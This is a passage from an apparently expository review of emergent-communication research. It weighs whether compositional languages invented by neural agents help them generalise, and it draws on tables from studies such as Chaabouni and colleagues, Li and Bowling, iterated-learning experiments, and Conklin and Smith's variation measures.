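| Values per attribute | Possible objects | Share sampled | Training objects per value | Accuracy on held-out objects |
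|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

The amount of training data was the same each time, but accuracy fell by 70 percentage points. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced variety, since agents that see red with nearly every shape have good evidence that colour and shape are separate. However, the agents in the sparser worlds also had more values to learn and fewer examples of each. With only two attributes, every new example of red also pairs it with a new shape, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of seeing more examples.

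Defenders of compositionality can accept everything up to this point. Their counting argument implies that memorising whole objects becomes a worse strategy as the world grows, so agents in large worlds should look for a better one. It also gives reason to expect that the better strategy will be a compositional code.

### Structure hardly predicts generalisation

Chaabouni and colleagues correlated accuracy on held-out objects with three measures of compositionality (topsim, posdis and bosdis), separately in each of 141 settings. The correlation was significant (p < 0.01) for at least one measure in only 4 settings. If compositionality and generalisation were unrelated, chance would produce between one and four such settings, depending on how strongly the three measures correlate with each other.

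This result is less decisive than it sounds, because each individual test was weak. With ten pairs of agents, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.8 to be significant at this level. Five of the eleven worlds also had fewer than 625 objects. Chaabouni and colleagues saw generalising languages only in worlds with at least 625 objects, so roughly half the settings had little chance of revealing a link.

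By a rough calculation, if the true correlation were 0.5 in all the other settings, it would have been significant in about seven to ten of them for each measure, compared with only two or three if it were 0.3. The observed correlation was significant in three settings for topsim, three for posdis and one for bosdis. These results count against a strong general link but are compatible with a modest one.

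The better evidence comes from individual languages, because it doesn't depend on statistical power. A single non-compositional language that generalises would refute the claim that compositionality is necessary for generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues looked closely at one setting in which many pairs generalised, with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among the languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.40 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

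None of these languages scored close to the maximum of 1 on any measure. The experiment therefore compares languages that are partly compositional to different degrees, and doesn't show how a fully compositional emergent language would have performed.

The same setting contained no highly structured language that generalised badly. To check this more widely, Chaabouni and colleagues pooled the successful runs from all settings, selected the languages that scored above 0.5 on a measure, and counted how many exceeded 80% accuracy on the test:

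| Measure above 0.5 | Share of languages above 80% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Posdis | 0.90 |
| Bosdis | 0.50 |
| Topsim | 0.11 |

In this experiment, agents with a high posdis almost always generalise, but agents with a low posdis can generalise too. Chaabouni and colleagues call positional structure sufficient but not necessary for generalisation.

I would hesitate to read much into the gap between 0.90 and 0.11, though, because pooling mixes worlds of very different sizes.

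In the single setting described above, languages with a high topsim generalised well, so the low figure for topsim must come from other settings, probably small worlds where hardly any language generalises. The figure for posdis could be misleadingly high if high posdis scores occur mainly in large worlds, where languages generalise more easily. The guarantee also applies only to random held-out combinations.

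### A leaky language

Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one language from this setting to see how a code can generalise without being fully compositional. The language has a posdis of 0.70 and over 99% accuracy on new combinations. Its messages have three positions, although with 100 symbols a compositional code would need only two, one for each attribute.

If we call the two attributes colour and shape, the third symbol carries 4.44 units of information about colour and 0.13 about shape, while the second carries 0.19 about colour and 4.16 about shape. These figures use natural logarithms, so complete information about an attribute with 100 equally common values would be log 100, or about 4.61. The first symbol carries 1.10 about colour and 2.01 about shape. It could repeat what the other two convey, or it could be noise that the receiver ignores.

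To find out, Chaabouni and colleagues took the messages the receiver had decoded correctly and shuffled the symbols in one or two positions across messages. For example, a message might keep its second and third symbols but get its first from a message about another object. The table shows how often the receiver was still right, for this language and a much more entangled one from the same setting.

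| Symbols left in place | Leaky: colour | Leaky: shape | Leaky: both | Entangled: colour | Entangled: shape | Entangled: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% | 61% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% | 3% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
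| First and second | 1% | 100% | 1% | 15% | 20% | 3% |

In the leaky language, the receiver identifies the colour correctly 89% of the time from the third symbol alone. Restoring the second symbol doesn't improve this, but restoring the first raises it to 100%. Similarly, the receiver identifies the shape correctly 68% of the time from the second symbol alone and 100% of the time from the first and second together. The first symbol is almost useless by itself, but without it the receiver identifies the whole object only 61% of the time.

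The first symbol is needed because the other two are ambiguous. The agents use only 98 symbols in third position for 100 colours, and 96 in second position for 100 shapes, so some colours and some shapes have to share a symbol. Suppose one symbol in second position stands for both "square" and "star". The first symbol can then show which one the sender means, much as the rest of a sentence shows whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river.

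Chaabouni and colleagues checked this explanation using cue validity, the probability of an attribute's most likely value given one symbol. The first symbol's cue validity for shape was significantly higher in messages whose second symbol was a poor guide to shape. The same was true of colour and the third symbol. They call this arrangement "leaky disentanglement".

The shuffling test may exaggerate how much the first symbol contributes to accuracy, because a shuffled symbol may lead the receiver to a wrong answer where it would have guessed correctly with no symbol.

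### An entangled language that generalises

A defender of compositionality could reasonably cite the leaky language as support, since two of its three positions do nearly what a compositional code requires. The entangled language in the table is harder to reconcile with that view, because it also exceeds 99% accuracy on new combinations but has a posdis of 0.05. Each of its three symbols carries between 1.7 and 2.2 units of information about each attribute, so no position specialises in one attribute.

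The shuffling results confirm this. With any two symbols in place, the receiver identifies the whole object at most 8% of the time. Rearranging the symbols within each message reduces this accuracy to 0%, so order matters too.

These agents can't be relying on a memorised list, because the test contains about 1,000 objects they never discussed in training. A receiver guessing at random would be right about once in 10,000 tries. The sender must therefore be producing new messages by some regular procedure that the receiver can undo, even though Chaabouni and colleagues could not work out what it is. The result shows that agents can generalise when no symbol has a meaning of its own, but not that they can do so with an arbitrary, holistic code.

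Entanglement has a practical drawback, however. When one symbol of a leaky message is wrong, the receiver can often still recover the colour or the shape, but with an entangled message it usually recovers neither. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new receivers learn the more compositional languages more easily.

### Agents need spare messages

A perfectly compositional code can describe 10,000 objects with exactly 10,000 messages, using two positions with 100 symbols each. But no pair of agents learned to communicate about 10,000 objects through a channel with only 10,000 or 15,625 possible messages. Agents succeeded at the next size tested, 125,000 messages.

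Across the worlds with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel in which any pair succeeded had on average 5.9 times as many messages as objects, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The average is approximate because the tested channel sizes were far apart. For 10,000 objects, the true minimum could be anywhere between 1.6 and 12.5 messages per object.

This finding casts some doubt on the proposal that a tight channel encourages compositionality. Kottur and colleagues had improved generalisation partly by cutting the vocabulary, but in these larger worlds, cutting the channel to the theoretical minimum stopped the agents from learning at all. Once the channel was large enough, extra messages did not harm generalisation. Across all the worlds combined, the correlation between channel capacity and test accuracy was only 0.14.

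Spare messages also help to explain why agents face so little pressure to make their languages compositional. The leaky language has a million possible messages for its 10,000 objects, so two colours can share a symbol as long as the rest of the message distinguishes them. The minimum may partly reflect the training method, since a code can exist but be hard to find by trial and error. Chaabouni and colleagues informally repeated their main results with another recurrent network, the LSTM, but could not get Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, to play the game successfully.

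### Natural images

In all these worlds, the agents receive each object as a list of attributes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) used photographs instead, from ImageNet (1.4 million images of animals and objects) and CelebA (200,000 images of celebrities' faces). The agents played a referential game in which the receiver chose among up to 1,024 candidates. The sender wrote ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages.

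Harder training games produced better generalisation. The table gives the results for faces, with 1,024 candidates in the test. For topsim, the researchers calculated the distances between inputs in two ways: from a pretrained network's representation of each image, and from 40 yes-or-no labels such as "glasses" or "blond hair".

| Candidates in training | Accuracy on new images | Topsim, from images | Topsim, from labels |
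|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Accuracy rose by more than 14 points while topographic similarity (topsim) barely changed. The correlation between image-based topsim and accuracy was 0.09 on ImageNet and 0.08 on CelebA, neither significant. Topsim computed from the CelebA labels didn't correlate significantly with accuracy either.

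Topsim therefore does not correlate with generalisation on natural images either. But Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues give several reasons why topsim might miss structure in these languages. The agents may combine unlabelled features, such as the shape of a forehead. The chosen distances may not suit photographs. With so many messages available, the agents may also use synonyms, which lower the score. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues did not report bosdis or posdis, the measure most closely connected to generalisation in 2020.

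The test images were also new only in a weaker sense, as photographs, because the researchers withheld no combinations of features from training and deliberately split CelebA so that the same people appeared in training and test. In a separate test with people the agents had never seen, single pairs still averaged 90.1%. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni likewise report in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* that agents with a partially interpretable code could communicate about kinds of object absent from training.

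Agents did much worse after a larger change of subject. When agents trained on ImageNet had to communicate about faces without further training, their average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. Two pairs of agents whose ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points scored 27.9% and 68.5% on faces. Some difference in their codes or networks that the ImageNet test had not revealed had a large effect, but Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues did not report whether the better pair's language was more structured.

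### Larger populations

In experiments with people, larger groups develop more systematic languages. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues tested whether larger groups of agents also develop languages that generalise better. They trained populations of 10 and 50 pairs, mixing senders and receivers at random.

Training 50 pairs takes far more computing power than training one, and that power could instead be used to train several pairs separately and keep the best. The researchers therefore also compared the populations with the best of ten separately trained pairs.

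| Training | New face images | New ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.00% | 96.09% |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.73% | 97.55% |
| 10 pairs | 91.06% | 95.78% |
| 50 pairs | 90.69% | 95.29% |
| 50 pairs with imitation and voting | 93.13% | 96.85% |

Population size alone brought no consistent benefit. In the last row, senders also periodically learn to imitate the most successful sender in a group, and all the receivers vote on the answer in the test. These two procedures helped on both datasets, although the best single pair still did better on ImageNet. The researchers calculated the correlation between topsim and generalisation only for single pairs, so these results don't show whether the correlation would also be absent in a population.

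*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) confirms that adding agents doesn't improve the language in the reconstruction game, and questions the practice of giving all agents the same learning speed and capacity. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), Michel, Rita and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to receivers adapting to each sender they meet. They propose dividing the population into sender-receiver pairs and limiting how far agents adapt to anyone outside their pair.

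Population size does affect structure when training is changed in other ways. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that larger populations develop more systematic codes when agents differ from one another or when each agent both sends and receives. In *From Grunts to Lexicons*, topsim rose with population size when agents also practised on their own messages, and levelled off at about 12 to 15 agents. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* reports that moving to four agents made compositional codes appear in every run. These findings concern how structure arises and do not by themselves show that it improves generalisation.

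### Later challenges

There appears to be no direct replication of the full 2020 grid from 2025 or 2026. El Kaddouri's bachelor's thesis, *Structural systematicity under varying meaning spaces* (2023), was a smaller study that varied the set of possible meanings. It also concluded that pressure to generalise need not produce a compositional language. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) stated that nobody had yet used neural agents to replicate the finding in humans that compositionality aids generalisation.

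Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offer an explanation for the lack of a link between compositionality and generalisation. They prove that the agents' loss is the sum of two parts. The information loss measures how ambiguous the sender's messages are, and the co-adaptation loss measures how far the receiver is from interpreting them optimally. Two agents can reduce the co-adaptation loss on training objects by adapting to each other in ways that fail on new objects. When Rita and colleagues limited this overfitting, the languages became more compositional and generalised better.

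Their result suggests that the standard training method obscures a connection between structure and generalisation. It doesn't explain how the entangled language reached over 99% accuracy under standard training. Improving structure and generalisation together also doesn't show that one causes the other.

Large language models have shown a clearer positive correlation between compositionality and generalisation. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), they learned an artificial language for objects that varied in shape, colour and amount, used it to communicate, and then labelled all 27 objects. Languages with a higher topsim generalised better (correlation 0.735). These models had already been trained on enormous amounts of human language, so unlike a newly initialised GRU, they may be biased towards words with reusable parts.

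By contrast, a holistic code failed to generalise in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026). The agents communicated precisely about the quantities they had trained on, using a separate message for each, but when given a larger quantity, they reused the message for the largest one they knew. The study suggests that the lack of compositionality may be responsible. However, going beyond the largest known number is a different task from recombining familiar colours and shapes, and the agents' codes lacked the kind of shared rule that must underlie the entangled language of 2020.

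## The case that compositionality helps new learners

A third position is that entangled codes can work perfectly well for the two agents that invented them, but compositionality helps agents that have to learn the language afterwards. Chaabouni and colleagues reached this position in a 2020 paper that also found almost no link between compositionality and generalisation for the original pairs.

### New receivers for existing languages

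For this experiment they returned to their largest world, with two attributes of 100 values each, and trained 30 pairs of agents for each of 12 channel sizes. They kept the pairs that reached at least 80% accuracy on held-out combinations. They then froze each sender, so that its language could no longer change, and trained three new receivers on each language, starting from random weights.

Each new receiver was either a GRU with 500 units, like the original receiver, a GRU with 50 units, or a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once instead of symbol by symbol. Chaabouni and colleagues measured learning speed by the area under the curve of training accuracy over time, which is larger when accuracy rises early. Once a new receiver had mastered the training objects, they tested it on the held-out ones. The table gives the correlations for messages of three symbols from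 a vocabulary of 100.

| New receiver | Posdis and learning speed | Posdis and accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GRU, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Topsim and bosdis give the same figures to within 0.03.

Structure therefore predicts generalisation for new receivers, although it hardly did for the original receivers in the same setting. Every language in the new experiment had already worked for one receiver on most of the held-out objects, so a new receiver that does badly has failed to find a regularity in the language.

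The significance tests are somewhat lenient. Chaabouni and colleagues count correlations as low as 0.27 as significant at p < 0.01, which requires about 90 observations, so they must have treated three receivers that learned the same language as three independent cases. With 30 independent languages, the threshold would be about 0.46. The feed-forward network's 0.35 is below that, but the other five figures in the table are above it.

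The link also weakens when messages are very long. These are the correlations of posdis with learning speed and then with accuracy on new combinations, for the large GRU:

| Message length | Vocabulary of 50 | Vocabulary of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
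| 12 | not significant | 0.39 / 0.38 |

With 12 symbols from a vocabulary of 50, the small GRU even shows a slightly negative correlation between posdis and accuracy (−0.28). But this is one of the settings tested, and for the large GRU the result holds in most of the others.

### Why a new partner differs from the original one

The large GRU has the same architecture as the receiver it replaces, so architecture can't explain why structure starts to matter. But the original receiver and the sender adapted to each other as they trained. When the receiver misread a message, the sender became less likely to use it, so the language drifted towards messages that a receiver with those starting weights could decode well. A new receiver starts from different weights, and the sender no longer adapts, so the receiver has to do all the adjusting.

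*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) describes the same problem from the sender's side, where an agent with only one partner can develop conventions that overfit to that partner. Rita and colleagues' co-adaptation loss formalises this idea.

A compositional code depends less on the agents' shared history. A new receiver can learn the symbol for red because it appears in many different messages, always with the same meaning. An entangled code has no symbols that a new receiver can learn this way.

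This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The senders developed their own languages, so languages with high posdis may also have differed in other ways, such as having fewer synonyms.

### Teaching the same language again and again

A year earlier, Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, had removed that uncertainty by writing the languages themselves. In their game, a receiver uses a two-symbol message to pick the right object out of five candidates, drawn from a set of 32 (eight colours, four shapes). They wrote one perfectly compositional language and made 100 others by shuffling which message goes with which object. The shuffled languages use the same messages, but their average topsim is 0.13 instead of 1. New receivers learned the compositional language much faster. Li and Bowling measured only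 how quickly success rose, not whether the receivers could identify objects left out of training.

They then asked whether a sender that has to keep teaching its language would settle on an easier one. One group of senders worked with 50 receivers in succession, each for 6,000 training steps, while the other kept a single receiver for all 300,000 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions, both groups ended with a success rate of about 97%. Topsim rose to 0.59 on average when the receiver was replaced, but fell to 0.51 when it wasn't, and those languages became harder to teach as training went on.

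A difference of 0.08 is modest, and 0.59 is well below 1, though some individual languages scored much higher. In one language from the reset group, every colour has its own first symbol and the second symbol gives the shape. The only irregular message is "ga" for the yellow circle, where the pattern predicts "gc". The most structured language without resets has a topsim of 0.83 and uses the same message for green and pink triangles.

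Li and Bowling's further experiments suggest that the gain in compositionality comes partly from the disruption a new receiver causes, rather than entirely from selection for languages that are easy to learn. Their training method gives the sender a small bonus for varying its messages. When a new receiver arrives, success drops to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing among five candidates. The sender then earns little reward, so the bonus counts for more and the sender tries other messages. When ten receivers were replaced one at a time, success dropped only to about 82%, and topsim stayed at around 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought topsim back to 0.59. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, the effect of resets was too small to detect.

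This may be one reason results on population size conflict. In *From Grunts to Lexicons*, topsim rose with population size even for agents that didn't practise on their own messages, and levelled off at six agents.

### Iterated learning

Li and Bowling replaced only receivers. Iterated learning, which researchers on language evolution had studied for decades, passes the language itself from one speaker to the next:

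1. A learner sees some of the pairs of meaning and message that its predecessor produced.
2. It forms a language of its own from them, and fills the gaps with whatever pattern it has found.
3. It uses this language to communicate, which penalises messages that could mean several things.
4. It produces pairs for the next learner, and the loop begins again.

The limit on what gets passed on, usually called the bottleneck, is enough to favour a regular language, even if no learner aims for one. Suppose there are 10,000 objects and each learner sees the messages for a random half of them. An arbitrary message for a single object has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the next learner, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten generations. If 100 of the objects are red, each learner sees a symbol that means red, whatever the shape, about 50 times.

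Frequent meanings are the exception. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, found that they can keep irregular messages while rarer meanings conform to the grammar, as in natural languages.

Step 3 matters because the easiest language to learn has one word for everything. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people learned an invented language for moving coloured objects and passed it on. Within a few generations, "tuge" meant anything that moved horizontally, and nobody could express colour or shape. In a second version, the experimenters removed such ambiguity between generations by keeping only one scene for each repeated word. Parts of words then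 acquired their own meanings, such as the prefix "l-" for blue objects and the suffix "-plo" for bouncing ones.

Limited training time can do the same job as limited examples. Jarvis and colleagues worked this out for deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. They break the mapping from meanings to messages down into separate patterns. A pattern that runs through many objects is strong, and one that concerns a single object is weak. In simplified notation, the strength that a learner has acquired after training for a time t is

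a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × e^(−2st)]

Here s is the strength of the pattern in the data that the learner sees, and a₀ is a small starting value. Because s also appears in the exponent, strong patterns are learned sooner. If a₀ is 0.001 and training stops at t = 6, a pattern of strength 1 reaches 0.99, while a pattern of strength 0.5 reaches only 0.22. The second generation learns from this output, where the weaker pattern has a strength of 0.22, and the pattern then reaches only 0.014. After the third generation, the weaker pattern is at 0.001, its starting value, while the stronger one is still at 0.98.

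In a single-layer network, all the patterns grow together, and each generation loses part of every pattern until none of the language remains. Jarvis and colleagues also prove that, in general, stopping a single generation at the right moment can't guarantee that only the unwanted patterns are removed. An important limit of their model is that the networks can't introduce new signals, so the regular part of the language must be there from the start. The proof therefore explains how iterated learning preserves structure and removes the rest, but not how structure first arises.

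### Iterated learning with neural agents

In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues built the loop into a game with 64 objects. Each generation starts with two untrained agents. The sender briefly studies pairs of objects and messages from the previous generation, and the receiver then practises with the sender. Next, the two agents play the game and both learn from the rewards. Finally, the sender names the objects for the next generation.

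The brief study period is the bottleneck. When a new sender learned a language with low topsim, the topsim of its own messages first rose above that of the language, then fell back to match it. If training stops while the sender's topsim is still higher, the sender has a more regular language than the one it was taught. Study periods of 1,500 to 2,000 steps led to an average topsim of about 0.94 after 80 generations, compared with 0.84 for 8,000 steps. With 100 steps it was 0.20, because the sender had learned almost nothing from its predecessor.

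Ren and colleagues also held back some of the 64 objects and compared four versions of the procedure:

| Agents replaced in each generation | Training accuracy (8 held out) | New objects, 8 held out | 16 held out | 32 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.6% | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Receiver only | 94.3% | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Sender only | 97.6% | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 98.6% | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

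Replacing both agents barely affects training accuracy but makes a very large difference to accuracy on new objects. Replacing only the receiver, as Li and Bowling did, also raised topsim but made no consistent difference to accuracy on new objects. This suggests that a modest gain in structure isn't enough to reliably improve generalisation.

The improvement is real, but the experiment used only 64 objects. Ordinary agents hardly generalise at all in worlds that small, and the experiment doesn't show whether iterated learning would add anything in a world of 10,000 objects. The agents that scored 84.7% were also new learners, because they had inherited their language instead of inventing it. The result therefore supports the view that compositionality helps new learners at least as well as it supports the claim that every pair of agents needs compositionality.

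Across runs with different study periods, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.928 between topsim and accuracy on new objects. Some of this correlation probably comes from pairs of agents that communicated badly about everything. The study periods ranged from 60 to 4,000 steps, and with 100 steps the agents averaged only 29% success at the game in the last ten generations. Chaabouni and colleagues, who found no such link in their 2020 experiment, had excluded pairs that communicated badly, so the two results may not contradict each other.

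Other work also suggests that passing a language to new learners favours compositional structure. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) found that chains of learners developed compositional codes where fixed pairs did not, but only for some input representations, and each condition was run only once. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* tightens the bottleneck further to strengthen the pressure towards compositionality.

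### People and networks learning the same languages

If compositional languages are easier for any learner, people and networks should find the same languages easy. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) tested this with ten languages that groups of people had created in an earlier experiment. Each language has labels for 23 scenes in which one of four shapes moves in some direction. The languages' topsim ranges from 0.09 to 0.85.

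A hundred people had already learned these languages, ten per language. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks, 100 per language, on the same scenes in the same order, with the same kinds of exercise. They also put the 23 labelled scenes in a prompt for GPT-3.5, a large language model, and had it complete the label for another scene.

Given enough training, the recurrent networks could memorise all the languages fairly well. The structured ones had an early advantage that shrank with further training, but for scenes the networks had never seen, the advantage grew. Networks that had learned a structured language produced labels that were more systematic and closer to those of other networks and of people. For one new scene in a fairly structured language, a person, a recurrent network and GPT-3.5 all produced "fas-a". In one of the least structured languages, their labels for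 a new scene were "kokoke", "seefe" and "tik-tik".

The difference between memorising and generalising helps reconcile this study with the results for original pairs. Two agents that train together for long enough can learn any code for the objects they practise on, but structure makes a lasting difference when separate learners have to extend the language and still agree.

The rise in the generalisation score is partly due to how the score is defined, however. The score works much like topsim, but compares the learner's new labels with its memorised ones. The languages have no labels for new scenes, so there is no correct answer to check against. Even a learner that faithfully continued an unstructured language would score low. Agreement between learners is better evidence, since two agents that independently produce "fas-a" could understand each other. But Galke and colleagues didn't have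 the learners play a communication game, so they didn't measure task accuracy.

### What an easier language is worth

It is unclear whether these experiments show that structure improves the task or only that it makes it easier to add partners. The benefit is hard to detect for the pair that invents a language. Li and Bowling's senders ended at 97% with or without resets.

A more compositional language can help a new receiver generalise more accurately, as well as learn faster. Chaabouni and colleagues tested new receivers on held-out objects only after the receivers had mastered the training objects, and those learning more compositional languages still did better.

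Even so, the advantage depends on the learner and the task as well as the language. Kharitonov and Baroni trained new receivers on the larger versions of language A (compositional) and language B (entangled). When the task was to name the two attributes, an LSTM receiver needed about 5 passes through the training data to master A and 20 to master B. It scored 97% on new combinations with A and 8% with B. They then changed the task so that the receiver had to output the difference and the sum of the two values, which are what B's symbols stand for. The receiver then needed 5.5 passes to master B and 20 to master A, and it scored 97% on new combinations with B and 6% with A.

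So a language is easy to learn when its symbols match what the learner has to produce. Compositional languages are easier to learn in most of these experiments because the learner has to recover colours and shapes.

The 8% also fits the shared-history explanation. Language B has a short rule, but no receiver helped shape it, and new receivers mostly failed to find the rule. The entangled language of Chaabouni and colleagues, which exceeded 99% on new combinations, had developed together with the receiver that decoded it.

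Factors other than compositionality also make a language easy to learn. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), a newcomer needed 10,000 interactions on average to learn the language of a population whose agents didn't imitate each other, but fewer than 5,000 when the agents imitated each other strongly. The agents that imitated each other strongly used fewer symbols and used them more consistently, but were slightly less successful. *GlossoGen* (2026) put new members into teams of language models that had developed their own codes, and let them learn only by observation. Newcomers who had seen more of the team's history did better, but their performance varied widely, partly because some of the codes had never worked well for the original team.

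How useful an easily learned language is depends on how many new partners there will be and whether they need to learn it at all. A developer who wants another receiver of the same kind can copy the trained one, even if its code is entangled. Ease of learning matters when copying is impossible, for instance because the new partner is a person or a network with a different architecture. Chaabouni and colleagues recommend compositional languages with such mixed communities in mind. Their feed-forward receivers come closest to that case, but in the main setting posdis predicted learning speed much less well for them than for receivers built like the original.

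## Do the measures miss structure that is there?

The entangled language of Chaabouni and colleagues had a posdis of 0.05, but agents using it still described over 99% of new combinations correctly. The dispute is over whether the language has no parts with meanings of their own, or has such parts but posdis can't detect them. If the second is true, the language is no evidence that agents can generalise without compositionality.

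### Variation in natural languages

Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith argue that the scores miss structure in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), which Conklin reprinted in his thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*. They start from a puzzle. If messages were arbitrary, agents would have no reliable way to communicate about thousands of objects they had never discussed. The languages must therefore have some structure, and natural languages suggest why the usual scores don't show it. People combine words into new sentences all the time, although their languages contain a great deal of variation:

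- Synonymy: "loves", "adores" and "fancies" mean roughly the same.
- Homonymy: "bank" has several meanings, and the context shows which one applies.
- Free word order: Basque has at least two equally correct orders for "Ollie saw Ernest".
- Entanglement: "went" expresses both going and the past tense in one form, where a regular "goed" would have a part for each.

Such variation can lower the scores sharply. Suppose language A from the nine-object example had separate symbols for colours and shapes, and the sender chose at random which came first. Every symbol would keep its meaning, but each position would carry equal information about colour and shape, so posdis would fall from 1 to 0. Bosdis ignores order and would stay at 1, but synonyms lower it. If each colour had two interchangeable symbols, the score of each colour symbol would fall from 1 to 0.49.

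Some researchers who design such measures acknowledge the problem. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) proposes a score called context independence, which is high when each concept has one symbol and that symbol has no other meaning. The paper also notes that natural language is not context-independent.

Natural languages can have very low topsim. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) machine-translated English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, and represented each sentence's meaning by a vector from a multilingual language model. Most of the languages had a topsim near zero, and Japanese had −0.2. The vectors only approximate meaning, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. But Japanese is clearly compositional, so a low topsim can't prove that a language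 lacks structure.

### Measuring the variation

Conklin and Smith measure the four kinds of variation separately. They work out how often each character appears in each position of a message, given one value of one attribute, such as "Ollie" as the subject of a sentence. From these probabilities they calculate entropies, which are low when the value determines the character and high when it doesn't.

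1. Synonymy is the entropy of the characters for a given value, taken at the position where it is lowest and divided by the logarithm of the number of characters.
2. Homonymy reverses the question, and measures how uncertain the value remains when the character is known.
3. Word-order freedom averages the entropies over all values of an attribute, separately for each position, and takes the lowest average. It is low if, for example, all subjects go in the same place.
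4. Entanglement compares these averages for two attributes: entanglement = 1 − max|F₁ − F₂| / max(F₁, F₂). Here F₁ and F₂ are the lists of averages, one number per position. If the same positions encode both attributes equally well, the lists are identical and the score is 1.

Each score runs from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a maximally variable one. Language A scores 0 on all four.

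Language B, which sends the difference and then the sum, scores 1 on all four measures. Like posdis, these measures relate each position to each attribute separately and don't use two symbols together, so they can't distinguish language B, which has a short rule, from a random codebook.

The word "synonymy" is also misleading for such a language. A speaker can usually choose freely between "loves" and "adores", but when the sender in language B describes something red, the object's shape determines which symbol it uses. The same can happen in any language whose sender always picks its most probable symbol, as in the tests of Chaabouni and colleagues. The choice between apparent synonyms may then depend on the rest of the object.

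### Conklin and Smith's experiment

The agents played a reconstruction game about simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood". Each sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 possible values for each, which makes 15,625 meanings. Messages had up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith trained the agents on 60% of the meanings, then tested them on a random 10% and on another 20% chosen to differ strongly from the training data in how the parts combine.

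They ran the experiment 20 times for each of three network sizes. The table gives averages from the point in training when each run did best on the harder test, and includes two artificial languages for comparison.

| Language | Random test | Harder test | Average variation | Entanglement | Topsim | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfectly regular | – | – | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
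| Networks with 250 units | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Networks with 500 units | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Networks with 800 units | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Artificial, random | – | – | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the emergent languages are more regular than a codebook but much less regular than language A. Even the perfectly regular language has a topsim of only 0.62 here, so the agents' scores of 0.14 to 0.21 look a little less poor.

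Smaller networks developed more regular languages, but they didn't generalise better, and if anything the most regular group did worst. Network size correlated with each of the four kinds of variation (0.67 to 0.69), but not significantly with accuracy on the harder test (p = 0.24).

Conklin and Smith looked for hidden structure in the 250-unit run with the freest word order. Its word-order freedom was 0.57, but the verb still tended to come at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end. This is good evidence that a language with a posdis of only 0.26 can have recognisable parts. It is less informative about the 800-unit networks, whose posdis of 0.08 is much closer to that of the entangled language of 2020.

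### A correlation that fades

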